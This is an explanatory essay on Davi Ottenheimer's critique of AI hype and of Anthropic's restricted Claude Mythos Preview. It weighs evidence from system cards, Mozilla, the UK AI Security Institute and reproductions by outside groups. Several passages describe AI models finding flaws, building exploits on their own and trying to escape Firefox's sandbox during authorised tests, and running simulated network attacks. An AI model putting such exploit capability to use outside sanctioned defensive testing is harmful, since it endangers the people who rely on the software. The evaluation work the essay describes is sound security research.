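# Davi Ottenheimer's critique of AI hype and existential-risk narratives

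## Who is Davi Ottenheimer, and how does he judge a claim about AI?

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer-security practitioner, consultant and writer with more than thirty years in the field. Since December 1995 he has run the blog flyingpenguin, which shares its name with his consultancy. He argues that AI companies promote wonder and fear about AI with evidence nobody else can check, and that this helps them escape accountability. His best-documented case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

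Ottenheimer has spent most of his career protecting other people's data. According to flyingpenguin's *About* page, he led security work at Yahoo!, VMware, EMC and MongoDB, among others. At MongoDB, a database company, he created the team that developed a way for customers to encrypt individual fields of a record before the database receives them. He co-wrote *Securing the Virtual Environment* (2012), a book on defending company systems against attack, and has announced a second on the security of big data. He has degrees in political science and philosophy from Macalester College and in international history from the London School of Economics, where he wrote a thesis on disinformation and asymmetric warfare. His training in history shows in his method, since he likes to compare a new AI product with an older disaster.

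He has also worked for Inrupt, which was co-founded by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web. Inrupt builds products on Solid, an open standard that lets people keep their data in personal stores and decide who may use it. Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (April 2025) gives his title as vice president of trust and digital ethics, as do undated profiles from RSA Conference and IANS. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026.

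### Early scepticism, 2016–2020

His doubts about AI claims go back at least a decade. On 3 August 2016 he gave a keynote, *Great Disasters of Machine Learning*, at BSidesLV, a security conference in Las Vegas. One of his examples was SegNet, a program that labels the parts of a street scene for a self-driving car. He quoted a report that it labelled more than 90% of pixels correctly and was "remarkably good", then pointed out that the praise came from "the people who made it". His next slides showed a result that he called a disaster, and he remarked that this was no longer the United Kingdom. He seems to have meant that SegNet's accuracy on familiar roads had not carried over to unfamiliar ones.

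Elsewhere in the talk he described a gap between what a system has learned and what its marketing leads buyers to expect. He called Tesla's figure of 130 million miles on Autopilot "intentionally misleading" because it did not account for human oversight. He was equally sceptical of safety research. Google had just published a guide to five practical problems in AI safety, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster, or from covering a mess instead of removing it. Ottenheimer relabelled all five as ways to "avoid cost" and listed six subjects he thought Google had left out: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The relabelling is glib, because a robot that hides a mess has failed even if the failure costs nothing. The list of omissions is more informative, since transparency and abuse became lasting themes of his.

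Ottenheimer still thought machine learning could do harm. In flyingpenguin's announcement of the 2016 BSidesLV keynote, he offered past failures as a guide to future catastrophes. A year later, in flyingpenguin's sequel, *2017 BSidesLV*, he wrote of "the rapidly increasing risk of a catastrophic-level failure". In the abstract of *Pwning ML for Fun and Profit*, he also mocked optimists for cooking statistics into a "techno-optimist soup" and expecting everyone else to swallow it. He was alarmed by systems that companies were already selling and by kinds of error with a long history.

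By 2020, Ottenheimer had turned his complaint into a procedure. In *Breaking Bad AI*, a talk that year at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering, he promised security teams a practical list of tests for AI projects, so that no project would go ahead without a security assessment.

### Integrity, the neglected aim of security

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three classic aims of computer security, known as the CIA triad. For a bank account, confidentiality means strangers cannot see the balance, availability means the customer can look it up when needed, and integrity means the balance is right and nobody has altered it without permission. In flyingpenguin's *Top 10 Security Disasters in ML* (2019), Ottenheimer argued that the industry should have shifted its focus from confidentiality to integrity after 2014. He developed the idea in two 2025 essays with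 Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer who was also Inrupt's chief of security architecture.

In the earlier essay, Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, the two men describe how the Web's priorities have changed. Availability came first in the 1990s, when the Web was about putting information online. Social media and online shopping then filled it with personal data, and confidentiality became the priority. They expect integrity to come first in the next stage, a decentralised Web full of AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf). They define integrity broadly, to include protection against tampering as well as accuracy, completeness and quality, from the moment someone collects the data. They count even the "undo" button as a primitive integrity measure.

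The later essay, Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, divides integrity into four kinds:

- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. In 2021 one mistaken command, which automated checks missed, took Facebook offline around the world.
- Processing integrity means that the system turns inputs into outputs correctly. In the North American blackout of 2003, which affected 55 million people, a control-room process had failed to refresh.
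- Storage integrity means that data stay correct while a system holds or transmits them. In 2023 a corrupted database file forced the US aviation authority to halt all departing flights.
- Contextual integrity means that information flows only where people would expect it to. A smart speaker that listens to family conversation and builds advertising profiles from it breaks this rule, even if every word it records is accurate.

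AI raises the stakes because a trained model takes its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by people, so a fault in the data becomes a fault in the model's behaviour. Schneier and Ottenheimer add that faults can enter at several levels (training, the model itself, its operation, its output) and that each level compounds the one before. The results may still look valid. A person reading them might notice an error, but an agent that moves money or runs equipment may act on it and pass it to other agents. Schneier and Ottenheimer therefore call for "verifiable chains of trust" between inputs, processing and outputs, which would let people check what a system did and correct it. They also want reliable logs, because nobody can assign responsibility for a failure without a record of how it happened.

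This is a persuasive account of how AI systems go wrong, but the claim that integrity now matters more than confidentiality or availability has less support. Schneier and Ottenheimer argue from examples, without comparing the number or cost of integrity failures with those of other kinds. Several of their examples would also fit the other two categories. The Facebook and aviation cases were outages, which most people would call losses of availability. They class a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations as a failure of storage integrity, though it was plainly also a breach of confidentiality. It is legitimate to trace each case back to bad data or bad processing, but a category that broad would seem the most important in almost any comparison.

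### His own interests

Inrupt sells the remedy the essays propose. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend Solid by name, and Inrupt used the first essay to advertise its Agentic Wallets, a product that gives AI systems access to personal data with the owner's consent. Schneier on Security also lists a third joint essay, from the Inrupt Blog in July 2025, that argues directly for Solid. According to a note on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer had also presented Solid on the podcast *Paul's Security Weekly* as an answer to worries about AI fakes.

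Ottenheimer also sits on the advisory board of Anjuna Security, which works on confidential computing, or processing data inside a sealed area of a computer chip. In an Inrupt paper, *Building Trustworthy, Hyper-personal AI Systems*, he proposed combining such hardware with Solid. He advises the consultancy Accenture, and IANS connects his advisory work with generative AI.

He also appears to build AI tools. Ecosyste.ms' *Wirken* (2026) describes a free, open-source program, begun in March 2026, that connects AI agents to messaging services such as Slack and WhatsApp. The developers' page does not name him, but the project's website carries the Ottenheimer name, and the design closely follows his argument. Wirken records each of an agent's actions in a log, where every entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer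 match and a checking program detects the change. Wirken runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, so whoever wrote it does not object to using the products of companies that Ottenheimer criticises.

These interests do not refute him, but he asks who benefits when other people raise an alarm, and the same question applies to him. Verification products have a better market when people distrust AI companies' assurances.

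### What he asks of a claim

Ottenheimer applied his standard of evidence most fully in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, which he wrote six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He repeatedly demands a baseline, named testers, a public record, and reproduction by outsiders, though he does not set out this standard as a list.

A number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a company announces that its model has found a thousand vulnerabilities, or security flaws, in software. Security teams already use fuzzers, tools that find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. According to flyingpenguin, OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software, passed 10,000 vulnerabilities years ago. A thousand more could be a breakthrough or an ordinary month's output. To judge, a reader needs to know what existing tools find in the same code, how many of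 the new findings are false alarms, and how many were already in public databases.

Unlike an unnamed "external partner", a named tester can be questioned and loses reputation if the result is wrong. For the public record, Ottenheimer looks for entries in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, severity ratings, disclosure dates, and confirmation from the maker of the affected software that the flaw was new. Reproduction requires version numbers, exact steps and, ideally, the test software itself. Research groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown flaws, routinely publish this sort of detail, and he sees no reason why an AI company should publish less. Read alongside his 2025 essays, he seems to be applying the idea of integrity to company announcements, since he wants to know where a figure came from, what happened to it before it was published, and whether anyone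 else can check it.

He does accept some claims about AI and hacking. In the same post he treats as verified that the AI firm XBOW topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding flaws, and that entrants in a US government competition found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours. He also accepts Google's report that its Big Sleep system found 20 unknown flaws in open-source software, and the security firm Sysdig's account of an AI-assisted attack that gained administrator access in eight minutes. His standard slips a little here, because Google and Sysdig were describing their own work, while the leaderboard and competition results were recorded by others. Ottenheimer calls all four "independently confirmed by the organization that did the work", but an organization can't independently confirm its own work. He could fairly reply that a modest claim needs less support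 than an announcement of a historic leap.

### Why hype and doom look like one problem to him

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Doomer" is a name, usually dismissive, for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe or extinction. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is security slang for using fear to sell products or policies.

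Ottenheimer judges hype and doom by the same test, although people often treat them as opposites. If a company says its model will help defenders, he asks how much faster anyone has repaired a flaw because of it. If the company says the model is too dangerous to release, he asks who decided that, on what evidence, and to whom they answer. Both claims credit the product with extraordinary power, and both can lead customers to buy it, whether from fear or excitement. In both cases, the seller may be the only party with the evidence.

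Ottenheimer describes FUD as a real capability "reframed as civilizational threat, by a party that benefits from the reframing". One of his precedents is Michelangelo, a real computer virus from 1992. By his account, John McAfee, who sold anti-virus software, predicted five million infections and sales tripled in a quarter, but the virus reached only a few thousand machines, about a thousandth of the forecast. When a reader of the Mythos post accused him of cherry-picking, Ottenheimer replied that he had never denied the model's improvements, since every release is a step forward "almost by definition". He said he objected to the distance between a step forward and "too dangerous to release".

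The test is harder to apply when the evidence is a security flaw. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, so an honest company may be unable to publish its best evidence for months. Another reader raised this problem under the post. The company can publish a digital fingerprint of each finding at once and the finding itself later, which proves that it had the evidence all along, but outsiders still have to wait before they can judge it.

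Forecasts are the other hard case, because an event that has not happened has no public record. Outsiders can still reproduce a test of what a model does today and examine the reasoning that leads from there to a prediction. But anyone who treated the missing record as a refutation would have to dismiss every warning of a first disaster, including the correct ones. Ottenheimer's test can show only that a warning is unproven, as his own 2017 warning of a "catastrophic-level failure" was.

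## Did Anthropic show that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model, so that flaws could be found and fixed before attackers had equally good tools. The case for withholding it depends on the model's ability both to find flaws (discovery) and to turn them into working attacks, or exploits (exploit development). A model can be good at discovery but poor at exploit development.

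In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on flyingpenguin on 13 April, Ottenheimer wrote that Anthropic's "step change" looked like "little more than a rounding error". He had gone through the model's system card, the document in which an AI company reports its tests of a model. Seven of the card's 244 pages covered hacking, and he was right that they contained no count of new vulnerabilities and none of the baselines or CVE entries he asks for. Anthropic referred readers to a separate launch post for its findings in real software, and the "thousands" came from its launch announcements. Citing Tom's Hardware, Ottenheimer added that people had reviewed only about 198 of the findings. A reader replied that the reviewers had largely agreed with the model's severity ratings.

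### The Firefox test

The best-known figure in the card comes from a test on Firefox 147. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of crashes in the browser, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Mythos had five runs per category, or 250 in total. In each run, it started from one category, surveyed the available crashes, chose a promising flaw and tried to build an exploit. It achieved full code execution, meaning it could run any instructions it chose, in 181 runs (72.4%). It gained partial control in another 29, for a combined 84.0%.

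Ottenheimer objected that this was hardly a test of Firefox. Mythos attacked the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines the engine or the browser's other defences. Mythos had not found the flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them in the next version. All of this is correct, and Anthropic disclosed it. His remark that a fuzzer gets through as many cases in a millisecond is irrelevant, because in each run Mythos was trying to build an exploit, which fuzzers do not do.

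His main objection concerns a second version of the test. Anthropic noticed that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from, so it ran the test again without the crashes from those two. Full code execution fell to 4.4%. This was a separate experiment, not a recount of the first 250 runs, and the published percentages fit another 250 runs with 11 full successes. Ottenheimer treated the 4.4% as the model's success rate on "the remaining 48 categories" and concluded that Mythos was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model.

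He was right to warn readers about the 72.4%. Most of the 181 successes exploited the same two flaws, so the figure does not mean that Mythos could exploit 72% of the flaws. But picking the easiest flaw was part of the task, and a real attacker needs only one that works. The highest possible score in the second test is also unclear, because Anthropic did not report how many of the remaining flaws were exploitable.

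The comparison with Sonnet also leaves out half of the second result. *Section 3*, hugobowne's online transcription of the card's charts, gives the share of runs in which Mythos still gained at least partial control as 85.2%, against 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6% for Opus 4.6. *Firefox 147*, also by hugobowne, puts Opus 4.6's rate of full code execution in the main test at 0.8%, or two runs in 250. Anthropic also reported that Mythos exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus exploited one, unreliably. The rise from two successes to 181 depended heavily on two flaws, but it was far too large to call a rounding error.

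Ottenheimer's criticism of the card's two public benchmarks was stronger. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos and Opus 4.6 both scored 100%, so the test could not show which was better. On CyberGym, Mythos scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, but in that benchmark the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to reproduce the failure. Neither result could show that Mythos was better at finding unknown flaws.

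### Could cheaper models do the same?

For evidence on discovery, Ottenheimer turned to AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, had tested other models on examples from Anthropic's launch. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight out of eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Ottenheimer described all eight as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but one was Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The eight were also not all small, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters.

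More importantly, Fort gave the models the single function that contained the flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked them to look for security problems, so they didn't have to search a huge body of code. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, only one of the eight recovered the full chain of reasoning, even with a hint in the question. At a reader's prompting, Fort also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Most still reported a vulnerability, and the 11-cent model did so in all three attempts. Fort acknowledged these limits and did not deny that Mythos was capable. He argued that the surrounding system, which narrows the search and weeds out false alarms, matters more than the model.

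Later attempts to reproduce the finding gave mixed results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), describes an experiment by the security firm Semgrep. Semgrep asked several models, including Opus 4.6, to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws, and none identified either one. AISLE's *System Over Model*, however, reported that cheap models could find real flaws across a whole codebase without being told where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar then ran AISLE's method on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. They could find the flaw, but it was hard to pick out among the many false alarms. Finding flaws cheaply therefore seems possible with a good enough system around the model, although the original eight-out-of-eight result did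 not establish this.

Ottenheimer's exchange with Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher credited with finding the FreeBSD flaw, shifted the argument towards exploits. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credited Carlini "using Claude" but did not specify the model. Ottenheimer wrote in the first version of his flyingpenguin post about the flaw (2026) that Opus 4.6 had found it before Mythos. Carlini emailed him on 21 April to say that he had used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since February. Ottenheimer published the correction in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026), though the revised text still refers in one place to a flaw "found by a prior model".

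In a second email, Carlini explained that he had built two scaffolds, programs that direct a model's work, and pointed both at FreeBSD. Mythos found the flaw and ranked it as most severe in the first scaffold, and wrote the exploit by itself in the second. He added that Anthropic had presented the case as an example of exploitation, so AISLE's detection test did not refute Anthropic's claim. Ottenheimer replied that most readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean that nobody had built such scaffolds or chosen the target. He also pointed out that the security group Calif.io had used Opus 4.6 to build a working exploit in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD published its fix.

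The Calif.io result is his best evidence on exploits because it shows that an older model could produce this one with help. The test was unequal because Calif.io started from a public advisory that identified the flaw. A single success is also consistent with the near-0% rate Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 working alone.

Ottenheimer also dismissed Mythos's discovery as "just retrieval". The developers of a related program had fixed the same code in 2007, and he said that fix was in the model's training data. He offered no evidence that Mythos had recalled it. If he is right, the eight models in AISLE's test may also have recalled the fix, which would make their success less impressive too.

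In May he reported his own experiment in flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*. He used Lyrik, a free auditing tool built on Wirken, which he describes as his own software, to run two cheaper Anthropic models on code featured in the Mythos launch. The run produced eight findings in two minutes and cost $0.745. Two findings matched flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The other six were unverified, and Ottenheimer said some might be false alarms. Lyrik did not try to build exploits.

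The run shows that cheap models can find two known flaws when given the code that contains them. Its log also lets outsiders check what the models did, which Anthropic's launch material did not. But the log is not proof that a finding is a real flaw, and the 75-cent cost does not include the human work of choosing the code or checking the results.

### Mozilla's 271 fixes

On 21 April Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by Mythos. Ottenheimer had asked for this kind of confirmation from a software maker, but he thought the figures were inconsistent. In flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), he compared the announcement with Mozilla's security advisory, which listed 41 CVE entries and credited Claude in only three. In February, by contrast, Mozilla had announced 22 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6 and credited Anthropic with 22 CVEs.

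The missing findings were inside "roll-up" entries, which group many flaws under one CVE number. Ottenheimer considered this explanation but rejected it because those entries credited Mozilla's own staff. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) explains that Mozilla's engineers group all internally reported flaws this way, and they had run Mythos themselves. Three roll-ups contained 154, 55 and 107 flaws. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because Mozilla's staff had also found some flaws by other means. The three CVEs credited to Anthropic came from separate, earlier reports and were not part of the 271.

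A reader had already pointed this out under Ottenheimer's post. Ottenheimer accepted that roll-ups explained the count but called the arrangement "attribution fraud", though Mozilla did nothing fraudulent by crediting its staff for flaws they found with a tool. In June, about a month after Mozilla's explanation, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) still contained the claim that the 271 "reconciles to roughly three", which is the clearest factual error in his case against Mythos.

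Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It also published a sample of its recent AI-assisted finds, including flaws 15 and 20 years old and several ways to escape the browser's sandbox, which fuzzers rarely find. Mozilla did not say which model found each flaw, but the sample contradicts Ottenheimer's suggestion that existing fuzzers already covered the same kinds of flaws.

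The numbers still call for caution, because Mozilla does not usually build exploits to test its severity ratings, and a single serious flaw is seldom enough to take over Firefox. The rise from 22 to 271 also does not measure the difference between Opus and Mythos, since Mozilla greatly improved the system around the models between February and April. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Its engineers also watched the models repeatedly try and fail to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. That result supports Ottenheimer's advice that companies keep spending on ordinary defences.

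### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

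The reader who accused Ottenheimer of cherry-picking had cited these results. Ottenheimer distinguished improvement from "too dangerous to release", noted that the networks were undefended, and quoted AISI's admission that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. This is a fair reading of AISI's evaluation, but his post went further and said that Mythos "cannot compromise a properly patched, properly configured target". His evidence was one sandbox test reported in the system card, in which Mythos found no new exploits. Patches protect only against known flaws, and Mozilla's experience shows that well-maintained software can contain hundreds of unknown ones.

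Ottenheimer also cited Mythos's failure on a simulated attack against industrial equipment. AISI had cautioned that the model got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack them. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished that attack in three of ten attempts and the 32-step attack in six. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten, as often as the first version of Mythos that AISI had tested, so the ability did not stay exclusive to Anthropic for long.

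The research group Epoch AI tried to separate the two skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

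Epoch AI was less sure about vulnerability discovery. Serious vulnerabilities recorded in May across 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but those organisations may have spent much more on looking for them. When Mythos scanned curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

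Curl is also a small target. The penetration tester points out that it has far fewer features than a browser or an operating system, and that the results from Firefox, a more complicated program, supported the opposite conclusion. The tester wanted more data before drawing a firm one.

These tests show that "rounding error" was the wrong description of Mythos's improvement in exploit development. It is still uncertain how much better Mythos was than other models at discovering vulnerabilities. The tests do not show that a general release would have caused a disaster, because none measured how much Mythos would help real attackers against defended targets. Anthropic had a good reason to be cautious, but Ottenheimer was right that its published evidence did not prove Mythos was too dangerous to release.

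Anthropic's wording in the card was milder than "too dangerous to release". It wrote that it had "elected to restrict access" and planned to block dangerous uses in future models for the general public. In June, Anthropic released a successor. Citing the new model's powerful capabilities, it offered two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and gave Fable 5 additional safeguards. That looks more like a staged release than a permanent judgement that the technology was too dangerous.

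### Is repair the bottleneck?

Ottenheimer also made an argument that does not depend on how good Mythos is. He wrote that a faster way to find flaws would mostly add to the backlog, because for a decade the main constraint on security had been deciding which flaws mattered and repairing them, not finding them.

Anthropic soon reported much the same problem in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic differed in thinking that finding vulnerabilities had been the constraint until recently.

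In his June summary, Ottenheimer compared 75 fixes with 23,019 findings from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. The comparison makes repair look slower than it was, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws by then, so maintainers had fixed about one in seven, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

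He also objected that Anthropic's 90.6% accuracy figure applied only to the 1,752 findings that people had checked. That is a good reason not to extend it to all 23,019 findings without knowing how Anthropic chose the sample. But he was wrong to call the figure a measure of human work, since it measures how often the people checking found that the model was right. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was also puzzled by how few flaws had been patched, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Schneier wrote the integrity essays with Ottenheimer and, according to the penetration tester's essay, also advises AISLE.

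Ottenheimer advised companies to postpone any decision based on Mythos until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised 90-day report was due. It is unclear whether Anthropic met that date, and a reader who asked about it under his summary received no reply. Anthropic did publish a ledger of the flaws it was disclosing. About five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 flaws in it marked as fixed and about ten times as many (2,096) reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed.

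The ledger does not record every repair; it lists fewer fixes than Mozilla made in Firefox 150 alone. Mozilla managed those fixes because more than 100 people contributed code, and few open-source projects could match that number. The evidence therefore supports Ottenheimer's claim about repair, particularly for software that volunteers maintain.

It also weakens his reassurance, in the same post, that a faster way to find flaws would mainly lead to faster patching because defenders would use it too. Finding flaws faster cannot speed up patching if repair is the bottleneck. A model that builds exploits quickly also gives attackers more chances to use a flaw before anyone fixes it.

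Ottenheimer had already argued that attackers have more unpatched machines than they can use, so extra flaws help them little. That may be true of attackers who will take any victim, but an attacker with a particular target may need a flaw that nobody has patched yet. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

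## Who gains when a company calls its own AI dangerous?

Ottenheimer thinks Anthropic had commercial reasons to call Mythos dangerous, regardless of its evidence. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, his April post on flyingpenguin, presents the launch as the latest case of FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt), in which a seller recasts a real capability as a threat to civilisation. In his account, the language of national security makes doubters look naive, institutions repeat the claim before anyone has checked it, and the laws or markets they create outlast the panic.

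According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Anthropic warned that wider access to its AI could have severe consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security".

In a follow-up post, flyingpenguin's *Cartel or Not?*, Ottenheimer argues that fear justified the list price of Mythos, which Anthropic set at five times that of Opus 4.6 ($25 against $5 per million input tokens). He does not consider that a more capable model may cost more to run, or that Anthropic turned away paying customers by restricting access. His June post, *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, points to a larger gain. It notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June, at a valuation near $1 trillion, and that Glasswing expanded to roughly 150 organisations the next day. The timing shows that Anthropic had a lot to gain from looking important, but not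 that it exaggerated the danger. Adding members also seems at odds with keeping the product scarce.

The technology writer Om Malik argues in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) that a company that confesses to building something dangerous looks like the one honest actor, so people stop asking for proof. He calls this "inoculation against scrutiny". That may happen, but the theory is hard to test. If critics treat silence about risk as concealment and candour as manipulation, then even if a company sincerely believed its model was dangerous, nothing it said would count in its favour.

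### The hackers of 1983 and the virus of 1992

Ottenheimer's first precedent is the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who broke into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and at several hospitals. In his telling, President Reagan then watched the film *WarGames* and asked his top general whether its plot could really happen. The resulting review led to NSDD-145, a September 1984 directive that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) authority over civilian government computers holding sensitive but unclassified information.

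The directive is real, but Ottenheimer gets the order of events slightly wrong. Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) traces NSDD-145 to Reagan watching the film in June 1983, two months before the 414s made national news. The general reported back about a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan had thought. So officials did look into the danger before acting on it, although the NSA was hardly neutral, since it gained power from the directive.

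Ottenheimer also says that the NSA's new authority over civilian systems "remains in force today", but Congress took most of it back. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for civilian agencies' unclassified systems to the National Bureau of Standards, and a new presidential directive replaced NSDD-145 in 1990. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which he traces to the same panic, is still in force.

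McAfee's forecast about the Michelangelo virus is a better precedent, because he sold the remedy. The usual estimate is that 10,000 to 20,000 computers lost data, which is more than Ottenheimer's "few thousand" but less than half a per cent of the five million infections predicted. The warnings themselves may explain some of the shortfall, since many people checked their machines before the virus was due to strike.

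Ottenheimer uses the 414s to argue that policymakers now succumb to such alarms 75 times faster. The directive NSDD-145 took fifteen months, while the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street chief executives to discuss Mythos within six days of its launch. The arithmetic is right, but he is comparing a signed directive with a meeting. Reagan questioned his general within days of seeing *WarGames*, so the first official reaction was about as quick in 1983.

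A binding order would be a fairer comparison for the directive. O'Connor recounts in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (2026) that US export controls took Anthropic's two most capable models offline worldwide in June 2026. That was two to three months after the Mythos launch, or roughly five to eight times faster than NSDD-145. Policy seems to have sped up, but by much less than Ottenheimer says.

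### What Glasswing's members get

Glasswing started with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and roughly 40 other organisations, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Ottenheimer notes that only the $4 million is cash. The rest is free use of Mythos, valued at Anthropic's own prices, for companies whose endorsement would help sell it. This is a fair correction to anyone who described Glasswing as a $100 million investment in defence, although companies do need credits to scan their code with Mythos.

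Ottenheimer is more troubled by the power that Anthropic acquired. The company decided by itself who could use Mythos, and nobody outside it could appeal, whereas governments classify dangerous information under laws, with some oversight from legislators and courts. Anthropic's partners could repair their products before their competitors had the tool. Ottenheimer expects companies with worse judgement to copy the arrangement. He exaggerates when he says that the partners all came from the industry's largest incumbents, since one was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. But his objection doesn't depend on whether Mythos was overrated, because the more dangerous a model is, the stranger it seems to let the company selling it decide who can use it.

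Ottenheimer called this arrangement a cartel. A reader replied that the word implies more coordination than the record shows, and suggested "private gatekeeping" instead. In *Cartel or Not?*, Ottenheimer responds by arguing that members could learn about unpatched flaws in one another's products, which is commercially sensitive information. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, can cover competitors who exchange information through an intermediary, and here the intermediary also pays them in credits. He adds that he is not a lawyer.

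Madhavi Singh, writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, shares much of this concern. She considers Glasswing a "concerted action" and thinks a court could treat its exclusivity as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. Google, for example, could secure its browser while smaller rivals waited. Singh presents this as a legal risk and suggests a modest remedy. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, and the department could limit what Glasswing's members share and how long they have exclusive access. It quickly reviewed collaborations among medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

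The reader's phrase was more accurate than "cartel". Neither writer cites evidence that members shared information about rivals' flaws, fixed prices or agreed to exclude anyone. Anthropic chose the members, and a seller can choose its own customers without running a cartel.

Another, innocent explanation for the restricted release is that defenders needed a head start on patching. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's approach as "public-spirited". Ottenheimer replies that serious security groups have handled flaws quietly since the first computer emergency response team opened in 1988. But those practices concern individual flaws and give little guidance on a tool that may find thousands.

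Ottenheimer's point about the publicity is better. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* calls gating and publicity "independent choices". Anthropic could have restricted Mythos without such a dramatic launch, though it still had to tell defenders that they needed to patch faster.

### A market for lemons

Ottenheimer also draws on an idea from economics, George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (1970). Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad car, or lemon, and the price falls to $4,000. The good cars disappear from the market because their owners can't prove they are good.

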